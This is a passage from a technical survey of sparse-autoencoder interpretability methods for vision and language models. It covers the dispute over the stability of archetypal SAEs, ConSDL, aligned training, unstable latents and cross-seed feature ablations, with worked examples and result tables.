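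MP-SAE stores about half as many weights as an ordinary SAE, because its encoder and decoder share the dictionary, but it takes longer to encode an image. A simple implementation compares the residual with every atom at each step, and the steps must run in sequence. With 32 active latents, encoding takes 32 rounds of comparison, where a TopK SAE needs one. The extra time matters little for a few thousand CLS tokens, but it matters much more for a pass over all of ImageNet's patches, which involves about 250 million vectors.

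## Archetypal dictionaries and the dispute over their stability

SAE training usually starts from random weights, and two runs that differ only in those weights can end with different dictionaries. If a latent for dog shadows appears in one run but not in the next, it may reflect the random seed rather than a concept the encoder uses. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to fix this instability by building every atom from real activations, and their dictionaries barely changed between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the dictionaries agreed because every run started from the same one.

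Fel and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. When they matched the atoms of two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was about 0.5. In an example with rabbit images, the second most important latent in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect.

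They interpret 0.5 to mean that about half the concepts reappear in a rerun and unrelated ones replace the rest, but the average would be the same if every atom had only a partial match. Chance alone would give much less, since among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom has a similarity of about 0.12. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a split between latents that reappear and latents that don't on the language model GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs and counted a latent as reappearing if another run had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. For DINOv2, Delisle and Tan's small experiment suggests more partial matches, since the median atom had a similarity of 0.40 to its closest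 match in another run.

### The matched distance between two dictionaries

A rerun can learn the same atoms in a different order, so a comparison has to pair them first. The Hungarian distance uses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, and takes its name from the algorithm that finds this pairing. For dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $n$ atoms each,

$$H(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\,\min_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \cos\big(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)}\big)\Big)$$

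where $\pi$ gives each atom of $D$ a different partner in $D'$. A distance of 0 means that the two runs found the same directions, and a distance of 1 means that paired atoms are perpendicular on average.

Suppose each run learned two atoms. The table shows their cosine similarities.

| | Run 2, atom 1: (0, 1) | Run 2, atom 2: (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1, atom 1: (1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Run 1, atom 2: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

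Pairing the atoms in their listed order gives distances of 1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.6. Pairing each run's first atom with the other run's second gives distances of 0 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The Hungarian distance is the lower average, 0.2.

A measure that takes less compute matches each atom to its nearest neighbour, even if another atom has the same match. Both atoms of run 1 would then match (1, 0), and the average distance would be only 0.1, hiding that run 1 has no close match for (0, 1). In large dictionaries the difference seems to be small. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbours to one-to-one pairing, the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets.

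Fel and colleagues report a stability score, the average similarity between paired atoms, so higher is better. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance comparable to $H$. Their definition also allows an atom to match the exact opposite of another atom, which can raise the score slightly.

### Atoms as averages of real activations

The new design borrows from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Their method describes each data point as a mixture of a few archetypes, and each archetype as a mixture of data points. Fel and colleagues apply the second half of this idea to the SAE's decoder:

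1. Divide the activations into groups with k-means clustering and represent each group by its average, the centroid. For ImageNet, they used 32,000 centroids.
2. Write every atom as a weighted average of the centroids.
3. Keep the centroids fixed and train the weights together with the encoder. At every training step, set negative weights to zero and rescale each atom's weights so that they sum to 1.

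If each row of $D$ is an atom and each row of $C$ is a centroid, the dictionary is

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

For example, with the centroids (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 4) and the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the atom is (2.5, 1.5). Every atom that these three centroids can form lies in the triangle with the centroids as its corners. For any number of centroids, this region is their convex hull.

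Centroids are averages, so they lie inside the cloud of activations and miss its extremes. The relaxed archetypal SAE makes up for this with a small trainable correction to each atom:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the atom in the example could move up to 0.1 away from (2.5, 1.5). A $\delta$ of zero gives the strict version. Only the decoder changes, so the design works with TopK, JumpReLU or another sparsity rule.

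The extra weights increase the compute and memory needed for training. A dictionary of 3,840 atoms needs about 123 million mixing weights for 32,000 centroids, compared with 2.9 million weights in an ordinary decoder for 768-dimensional activations. After training, a user can compute $D$ once and discard $W$.

The argument for stability is that an archetypal atom has to stay near the data, while an ordinary atom can drift anywhere. How much this constraint rules out depends on where the activations lie. If they all lie on one side of zero, no atom in the hull of the centroids can point to the other side. But Fel and colleagues report standardizing the activations, which moves their mean to zero, along with the mean of the centroids weighted by cluster size. With thousands of centroids spread over all 768 dimensions, the hull surrounds zero, so it contains short atoms in every direction. A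 large latent value can make up for an atom's short length. On centered data, the strict constraint therefore limits the length of atoms but not their direction, although training may rarely reach the short atoms that mix many centroids.

The paper also proves a stability bound, but it is too loose to help, so the case for archetypal SAEs rests on the experiments. Under the bound, dictionaries from two runs on the same data can differ by up to $2\sqrt{n}\,\|A\|_F$, where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all activations. With a million activations of length 1, that is $2{,}000\sqrt{n}$. Any two dictionaries whose atoms have length at most 1 differ by no more than $2\sqrt{n}$, so the bound holds even if the two dictionaries disagree completely.

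### Results on five vision models

Fel and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP, a ViT trained on class labels and two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. They trained the dictionaries on ImageNet for 50 passes, usually with an expansion factor of 5. For DINOv2, each pass covered more than 250 million tokens.

The table shows their detailed comparison on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90% of latent values at zero. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF are older methods that factor the activations into a dictionary and coefficients. Distance from data is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the closest real activation, averaged over atoms.

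| Method | R2 | Stability score | Distance between runs (1 − score) | Distance from data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.451 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal with TopK | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.073 | 0.060 |

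The relaxed archetypal SAE had the stability of the older methods and nearly the same R2 as TopK. Stability alone is a poor goal, since Convex-NMF had the highest stability score but by far the worst reconstruction. In a separate archetypal SAE for DINOv2 with registers, reconstruction error was similar for all tokens except the CLS token, which had the highest. That fits the difficulty of training on mixed token types, since few centroids are likely to represent CLS tokens.

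A second test checked whether the dictionary contains the directions that a classifier uses. Each ImageNet class has a weight vector in the model's final layer. The plausibility score is the similarity between each of these vectors and its most similar atom, averaged over all classes. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match for every class.

| Encoder | Atoms | TopK | Strict archetypal | Relaxed, δ = 1 |
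| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.230 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.132 | 0.208 | 0.150 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

Archetypal dictionaries scored much higher, except for some small, relaxed ones. Their starting point may explain some of this, because the centroid of a cluster of goldfish activations, for example, probably already points roughly toward the goldfish weight vector. The comparison has no TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids, so it cannot separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point.

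The third test, the identifiability benchmark, checks whether an SAE recovers concepts that are known in advance. Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and cocktails, and combined four different objects into each image. They built 12 such datasets, each with 9 to 20 kinds of object, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were kinds. For each kind, they found the single latent and threshold that best predicted whether an object of that kind was present.

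On DINOv2, average accuracy was 81.4% for TopK, 94.8% for the strict archetypal SAE and 94.5% for the relaxed one. The other three encoders in this test gave similar results. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time, so TopK may have recovered little in the larger datasets. Archetypal SAEs clearly did better, but the benchmark uses tiny dictionaries and one pooled vector per image, so it does not show that the advantage persists with thousands of latents and ordinary photographs.

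The evidence on ordinary photographs consists of examples. A relaxed archetypal SAE with 16,000 atoms had latents for the shadows of dogs, for barbers but not their customers, and for the edges of petals. In images of rabbits, its top five latents separated ears, face, body and paws more clearly than a TopK SAE's did.

### Stability without convergence

Brzozowski and Chung accept that the final archetypal dictionaries are similar but dispute the explanation. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. If every run uses the same centroids, all the dictionaries are identical before training. The encoder weights and the order of the training data can still differ between runs, but these differences can only move the dictionaries apart. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from unrelated random dictionaries and had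 to find the same atoms independently.

They therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move closer together during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the atoms, because runs that start from the same dictionary and train very little will also agree.

The objection assumes that the original runs shared their centroids. Fel and colleagues say they changed the algorithm's random seed but do not say whether they repeated the clustering for each seed. The pseudocode treats the centroids as a fixed input, so sharing them would be the natural way to run the experiment. If they repeated the clustering with different seeds, the starting dictionaries would have been similar but not identical.

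### Separating the constraint from the starting point

To test their explanation, Brzozowski and Chung used the archetypal SAE's public example notebook, which trains on DINOv2 patch vectors from images of a single class, rabbits. They repeated the test on layer 6 of the small language model Pythia-160M. In both cases they centered the activations and trained for 20 passes.

| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2: Hungarian distance | DINOv2: R2 | Pythia: Hungarian distance | Pythia: R2 |
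| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, same centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

For DINOv2, starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the centroids reduced the distance between runs from 0.433 to 0.068 and hardly changed R2. Adding the archetypal constraint to the same start raised the distance to 0.243 and lowered R2 by 0.028. The constraint was therefore unnecessary for stability here and even reduced it. The ranking was the same on Pythia, but the constraint worsened reconstruction much more.

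The paper lists a fourth condition, an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, which gave exactly the same results as the TopK SAE that started from centroids. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the two programs perform the same calculation without the constraint, so the match is not separate confirmation.

The ablation shows that a shared start is enough for stability, but not whether the constraint helps different starts converge. A further experiment tested this by training SAEs with 4,096 latents on 50 million tokens of text, again at layer 6 of Pythia, and tracking the nearest-neighbour distance between two runs. Two archetypal SAEs with random mixing weights converged from 0.88 apart to about 0.35, which was about twice the final distance of 0.17 between two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts. When both archetypal runs started from the centroids, their distance stayed at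 zero.

This test may be harder on the archetypal SAE than normal use. A random average of thousands of centroids lies close to the overall average, so the atoms can start out short and nearly uninformative. Starting each atom at a single centroid avoids this. The same learning rate can also have different effects in the two designs, because one training step can change many of an atom's mixing weights at once and may move the atom much further than a step on an ordinary decoder would. A fairer test would repeat the clustering with a new seed for every run, so that the runs start from different but sensible dictionaries, and would tune the learning rate for each design.

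The two Pythia experiments also gave different results. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at a distance of zero from each other in the long training run but ended 0.170 apart in the ablation. The experiments used different text, amounts of training and distance measures, and the paper does not identify which of these caused the gap.

### How an uncentered average inflates similarity

The second part of the objection concerns the cosine measure. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. If all the atoms share a large offset, they point in roughly the same direction even when they represent different things. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting the shared part, (0, 0, 2), leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a similarity of zero.

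Brzozowski and Chung measured an average similarity of 0.298 between pairs of centroids in DINOv2. Centering reduced it to −0.001, and for Pythia it reduced the average from 0.362 to 0.002. The purpose of centering here is to make the distance meaningful, though it also helps prevent dead latents.

A simple model shows how much the offset could matter. Suppose every atom is the sum of a shared offset of length $m$ and an individual part of length $s$, perpendicular to the offset. If the individual parts of two atoms have similarity $\rho$, the distance between the full atoms is

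$$1 - \cos = \frac{s^2}{m^2 + s^2}\,(1 - \rho)$$

The fraction is the share of each atom's squared length that comes from its individual part, which is about 0.70 if unrelated atoms have an average similarity of 0.298. The offset would then shrink every distance by about 30%, so a true distance of 0.458 would appear as 0.32. The published distance for the relaxed archetypal SAE was 0.073. On these assumptions, the offset could have exaggerated the stability but could not have produced most of it, so the shared start is the more important part of the objection.

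It is unclear whether the offset was present in the original experiments. The 2025 paper reports that "the data matrix A was element-wise standardized", which would have removed the offset by subtracting each dimension's average before dividing by its standard deviation. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the example notebook or in Overcomplete, the accompanying library, and conclude that the published scores lack the correction. Their audit is good evidence about the public code, but the large ImageNet experiments may have used additional preparation scripts.

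Another measurement in the 2025 paper is compatible with an offset. The relaxed archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of 5.89, compared with 141.6 for TopK. Stable rank is the total squared length of all atoms divided by the largest amount of it along any one direction, so the strongest direction accounted for about 17% of the total in the archetypal dictionary and 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues regard a low rank as a sign of useful structure, but a shared offset or a dominant principal component in the activations would also lower it. Repeating the measurement on centered atoms would distinguish useful structure from an offset.

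### How far the objection reaches

If all runs start from the same dictionary, their agreement at the end cannot show that the data led them to it, however large the experiments are. So if the published runs shared their centroids, their stability scores do not establish that archetypal SAEs find more reproducible concepts.

The experimental claim that the constraint hinders convergence rests on only one layer of one language model. The DINOv2 ablation did not include an archetypal SAE with a random start, so nobody has reported whether the constraint helps or hinders convergence on an image encoder. The DINOv2 results also come from a single class of images. R2 was 0.54 to 0.57, compared with about 0.89 for the TopK and archetypal SAEs in the original ImageNet comparison, so the SAEs were operating under quite different conditions. Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the reference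 code and did not vary them, and they acknowledge that other settings or longer training could change the ranking.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026. The Kempner Institute's documentation for Overcomplete, *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, describes the constraint as "stabilizing training" but does not mention the role of the starting point. Independent evidence is also missing. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) repeats the objection while proposing a competing method. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond SAEs* that it is unclear whether earlier gains in consistency hold under matched settings, but they leave archetypal SAEs out of their comparison for another method, ConSDL.

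Researchers could settle the question for image encoders with existing methods. They could train archetypal and ordinary TopK SAEs on the same varied set of images, with three kinds of start: random, centroids shared by all runs, and centroids clustered separately for each run. Reporting the distance before, during and after training would show whether the dictionaries converged or only stayed close to where they began.

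### Remaining benefits and uses for a shared start

The objection does not affect how archetypal atoms are constructed. A user can still inspect the centroids with the largest weights in an atom and look at the images behind them, which an ordinary decoder does not allow. The constraint also limits the length of atoms. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat the plausibility and identifiability tests, so their results do not contradict the better scores on those tests. But the initialization may explain part of that improvement, so a TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids is the right baseline there too.

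The relaxed archetypal SAE's atoms lie much closer to real activations than TopK's, with an average distance to the nearest activation of 0.060 compared with 0.551, partly because they are built from centroids. This closeness could be useful for steering, because a direction that resembles no real activation may have unpredictable effects on the encoder. The 2025 paper did not test steering, so this advantage is hypothetical.

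A shared initialization is useful when the aim is to keep a dictionary consistent rather than to prove that its concepts are real. Suppose a museum has labelled thousands of latents and then adds new photographs. Retraining from a random initialization would scramble the numbering and replace some atoms. Starting from the same centroids, or from the old dictionary, should preserve more labels, though someone would still have to check the atoms that moved. In the DINOv2 ablation, a shared initialization made an ordinary TopK SAE consistent with almost no loss of reconstruction, so this is the simpler choice if stability is the only reason to consider an archetypal SAE. The clustering can take fairly little compute, since Brzozowski and Chung used a sample of 500,000 tokens to find 4,096 centroids for their long Pythia runs.

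A shared initialization can also be built from independent runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many separately trained GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining atom reappeared. They then initialized new SAEs with 16,384 latents from the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, while SAEs initialized from the least repeatable atoms did much worse. The evidence that the atoms are reproducible comes from the independent runs. Agreement between the new SAEs would add no further evidence, because they share an initialization.

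## Other ways to make separate training runs agree

It is harder to make runs agree when each has its own random start. ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) tries to do this by removing the SAE's encoder.

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder causes runs to disagree. It computes every latent value in a single pass, using the same weights for all inputs, and training then uses these values to update the atoms. When a value is wrong, the update moves the atom to compensate for the error. Runs with different starting weights make different errors, so their atoms may settle in different places.

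### ConSDL step by step

ConSDL solves a small optimization problem for each input. A training step has four parts:

1. **Sparse coding.** With the current dictionary held fixed, find the latent values $z \ge 0$ that minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{pre}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The solver is FISTA, an algorithm from 2009. Each iteration changes the values slightly to reduce the error, subtracts a small constant from each and sets negative results to zero. A momentum term speeds this up.
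2. **Refitting.** Keep only the latents that are still active, drop the penalty and adjust their values for a few more iterations. This undoes the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. **Similarity penalty.** For each active latent, find the most similar atom among the others active on the same input. Add a penalty if their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen margin.
4. **Dictionary update.** Hold the latent values fixed and move the atoms and the bias to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty. Then rescale every atom to length 1.

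The five-atom example from the background section shows the effect of the first two parts. The centred input is (1, 2, 3), and $\lambda$ is 0.3.

| Latent | Atom | Untrained ReLU encoder | Sparse coding | After refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
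| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Squared error* | | 4.84 | 0.19 | 0 |

FISTA starts with all values at zero, so its first iteration only takes the dot product of the input with each atom, as the untrained encoder does, and shrinks the results. Later iterations account for the overlap between atoms. In this example, they switch off latent 1 because latents 2 and 4 already cover its part of the input.

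### Testing the encoder on artificial data

To check whether the encoder is at fault, Choi and colleagues made artificial activations from known atoms. Each 768-dimensional activation was a sum of about 60 atoms from a dictionary of 3,072 to 12,288 random directions. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on a million activations, froze the dictionaries and replaced the encoder's latent values with values computed with FISTA.

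In the table, dictionary recovery is the average cosine similarity between matched true and learned atoms. Value recovery is the average correlation between the true and estimated values of matched latents.

| SAE | True atoms | Dictionary recovery | Value recovery, encoder | Value recovery, FISTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
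| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

With the smallest dictionary, both SAEs found the right atoms, but their encoders estimated the values poorly. FISTA fixed most of this error. With the largest dictionary, the atoms were wrong, so improving the values after training was not enough. ConSDL, which uses the better values throughout training, had a dictionary recovery of 0.98 and a value recovery of 0.94 with 12,288 atoms.

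These results support the hypothesis but don't isolate the encoder's effect, since ConSDL also adds refitting and the similarity penalty. The data also suit the method unusually well because every activation is an exact sum of a few independently chosen atoms, whereas real concepts often occur together. ConSDL had more trouble when a few atoms were much more common than the rest. With 9,216 atoms whose frequency fell in proportion to their rank, it still recovered the dictionary well (0.94), but it used 128 latents per activation when the data contained at most 60 atoms on average.

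### Agreement on CLIP and DINOv2

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues trained every method on all tokens from the second-to-last layer of the Base models of CLIP and DINOv2. They trained for one pass over ImageNet with each of three random seeds. The dictionaries had expansion factors of 4, 8 or 16 and an L0 of about 32, 64 or 128.

They measured agreement in two ways. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between atoms after one-to-one matching, which equals one minus the Hungarian distance. Latent-value agreement is the average correlation between the values of matched latents on the same tokens. Both are needed because latents with identical atoms can be active on different patches.

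The table shows averages over the nine combinations of size and sparsity. iSAE is a TopK variant also designed to make separate training runs agree. It allows negative latent values and discourages dictionaries in which different sets of latents give nearly the same reconstruction.

| Method | CLIP, dictionary | CLIP, latent values | DINOv2, latent values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
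| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MP-SAE | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

On DINOv2, ConSDL's dictionary agreement was 0.84, only 1.6% above the best baseline. TopK scored 0.73 and Matryoshka 0.50. ConSDL's clearest advantage is therefore in the latent values. MP-SAE and iSAE learn similar atoms across runs, but the latents for those atoms take quite different values on the same tokens.

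The CLIP averages hide large differences between settings. Each cell below gives dictionary agreement first and latent-value agreement second.

| Expansion factor | L0 | ConSDL | TopK | MP-SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.63 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.63 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.63 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.44 |
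| 8 | 64 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.44 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.44 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.27 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.27 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.28 |

With the largest dictionary and an L0 of 32 or 64, MP-SAE's dictionaries agreed better across runs than ConSDL's. MP-SAE's scores barely changed with L0, apparently because the three sparsity levels used the same trained dictionaries. ConSDL had the highest latent-value agreement in all nine settings. The paper gives both 0.66 and 0.74 for ConSDL in the last setting, so the size of its lead there is uncertain, but both values are above the best baseline's 0.59.

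Part of ConSDL's lead may come from tuning. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, the researchers tried several penalties near each target L0 and kept the one with the highest product of dictionary agreement and usable atoms, whereas for the TopK methods, the target L0 fixed $k$. ConSDL also reconstructed CLIP's activations less accurately than TopK. With an expansion factor of 16 and an L0 of 64, it left 10% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% for TopK.

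In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 ConSDL atoms had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU. Many ConSDL latents are also narrower than ReLU's. One ReLU latent for beer bottles corresponds to five ConSDL latents, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. This detail can be useful, but it resembles the splitting that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent. Several runs can learn the same narrow latents and still have none for the broad concept.

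### How duplicate atoms inflate agreement

Choi and colleagues also removed parts of ConSDL to see what each one contributes. The table shows CLIP dictionaries with 12,288 latents and an L0 between 110 and 130.

| Version | Dictionary agreement | Latent-value agreement | Duplicate atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
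| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| Full ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

The version with only refitting agreed better between runs than the full method, but almost half its atoms were near-copies of others. If each run has a hundred atoms for the same direction, one-to-one matching finds a close partner for all hundred, which raises the average even though the runs agree on only one concept.

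Removing near-copies with a similarity above 0.6 from the version trained without the similarity penalty eliminated 41% of its atoms and lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.78. The full method also scores 0.78, so the penalty doesn't improve agreement on distinct atoms. It does produce far more of them, so choosing between the two versions by agreement alone would favor the worse dictionary.

Refitting made more difference on the language model Pythia-160M. Without it, sparse coding left 9,767 of the 12,288 latents dead and reached an R2 of 0.69. Refitting eliminated the dead latents and raised R2 to 0.92.

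### What the extra computation costs

ConSDL runs 30 FISTA iterations and five refitting iterations for every token. On an H100 GPU, training with 12,288 latents took 8.77 microseconds per CLIP token, compared with 0.84 for TopK. One pass over ImageNet's 252 million tokens would therefore take about 37 minutes with ConSDL and 3.5 with TopK, not counting the image encoder's computation.

ConSDL is also slower after training, because it has no fast encoder. Computing latent values for the same tokens would take about 34 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for TopK and about two hours for MP-SAE with 128 active latents.

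These times are manageable for a Base-size encoder. But all four models in the study have 768-dimensional activations and at most 162 million parameters, and the largest dictionary has 12,288 latents. It is unknown whether the gains hold for larger encoders, which would also need more computation.

### Aligned training

Another approach takes less compute: it keeps the encoder but restricts its weights. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung tie each latent's encoder row $w_i$, which determines when the latent activates, to its atom $d_i$. All their evidence comes from two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

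In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder row $w_i$ and decoder atom $d_i$ can point in unrelated directions. Brzozowski and Chung found that the inner product $w_i \cdot d_i$ was near 1 for many latents and near 0 for many others. Latents with a higher inner product tended to have a closer match in a separately trained dictionary, with a correlation of 0.65.

The target of 1 follows from a simple case. Suppose one latent without biases has to reconstruct $x = \alpha d$ on its own. Its value must be $\alpha$, so $w \cdot (\alpha d) = \alpha$, which gives $w \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training imposes this on every latent by training a free vector $a_i$ and computing the encoder row from it:

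$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

For example, if the atom $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $a_i$ is (1, 0), their inner product is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times the atom to $a_i$ gives an encoder row of (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with the atom is 1. The method needs no extra loss term or hyperparameter.

On Gemma, TopK dictionaries from different seeds were more similar with aligned training than without it. The share of dead latents also fell, from about 20% to almost zero in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Brzozowski and Chung matched each atom to its nearest neighbour, so duplicate atoms could also raise the measured similarity. Fewer dead latents may explain another part of the gain in similarity, since a dead latent's atom can stay close to its random start.

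Aligned training is unlikely to revive latents that are dead before the first step because of an uncentered average, since an SAE that starts with unit-length atoms and uses the transposed decoder as its encoder already satisfies the constraint. The constraint also allows absorption. In the earlier example of an absorbed dog latent, the encoder row (1, −2) and the atom (1, 0) have an inner product of exactly 1, as the constraint requires.

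### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

A latent that does not reappear in another run may still represent something real. For example, one run might learn the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The matched atoms have a similarity of only 0.71, but both pairs span the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in language models, mainly GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The atoms of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer directions than those of stable ones, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the activation dimension, compared with about 80%. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also described another run's unstable atoms well.

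An experiment with artificial data showed that crowding many concepts into few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable. The data had 80 true atoms in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while the atoms that SAEs learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

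More training didn't eliminate unstable latents in GPT-2, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These latents also contributed little to the reconstruction. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity, still did much less damage.

Some of these results will not transfer to images. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had fewer unstable latents (0.3% to 0.6%) than TopK SAEs (5% to 12%), but in the CLIP comparison above, ReLU dictionaries agreed less across training runs than TopK ones.

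Choi and colleagues provide the closest evidence from an image encoder. They grouped similar atoms in CLIP dictionaries and compared the groups' average directions across runs. With 192 atoms per group, ConSDL's groups agreed as well as two clusterings of the same dictionary did. With three atoms per group, agreement was 88% of that level. Coarse structure was therefore more reproducible than fine structure, but this test compared average directions rather than subspaces.

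### Carrying an ablation from one SAE to another

Similar atoms matter less to someone who wants to edit an encoder than whether the edits have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP. An ablation subtracts one latent's contribution from every token at a layer and runs the remaining layers on the result. The output test works as follows:

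1. Pair each latent with one in an SAE from another random seed, using one-to-one matching of the atoms.
2. Ablate the first latent and record the change $\delta$ in the encoder's final tokens.
3. Restore the original activations, ablate the matched latent and record the change $\delta'$.
4. Compute the output error over held-out images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

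A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. For example, a matched ablation with the right direction but half the size would just pass.

For each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs on the tokens of 4,000 photographs and tested 2,560 matched pairs. A match counts as strong if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 both between the two atoms and between the two encoder rows.

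| Encoder and layer | Latents | L0 | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 Base, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP Base, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2 Base, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The pass rates are far above chance. When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and no latent passed when its match came from an SAE whose atoms stayed random. The differences between the settings are harder to interpret because layer, dictionary size and L0 vary together. The layer 6 SAEs are very dense, which may lower their pass rate regardless of depth.

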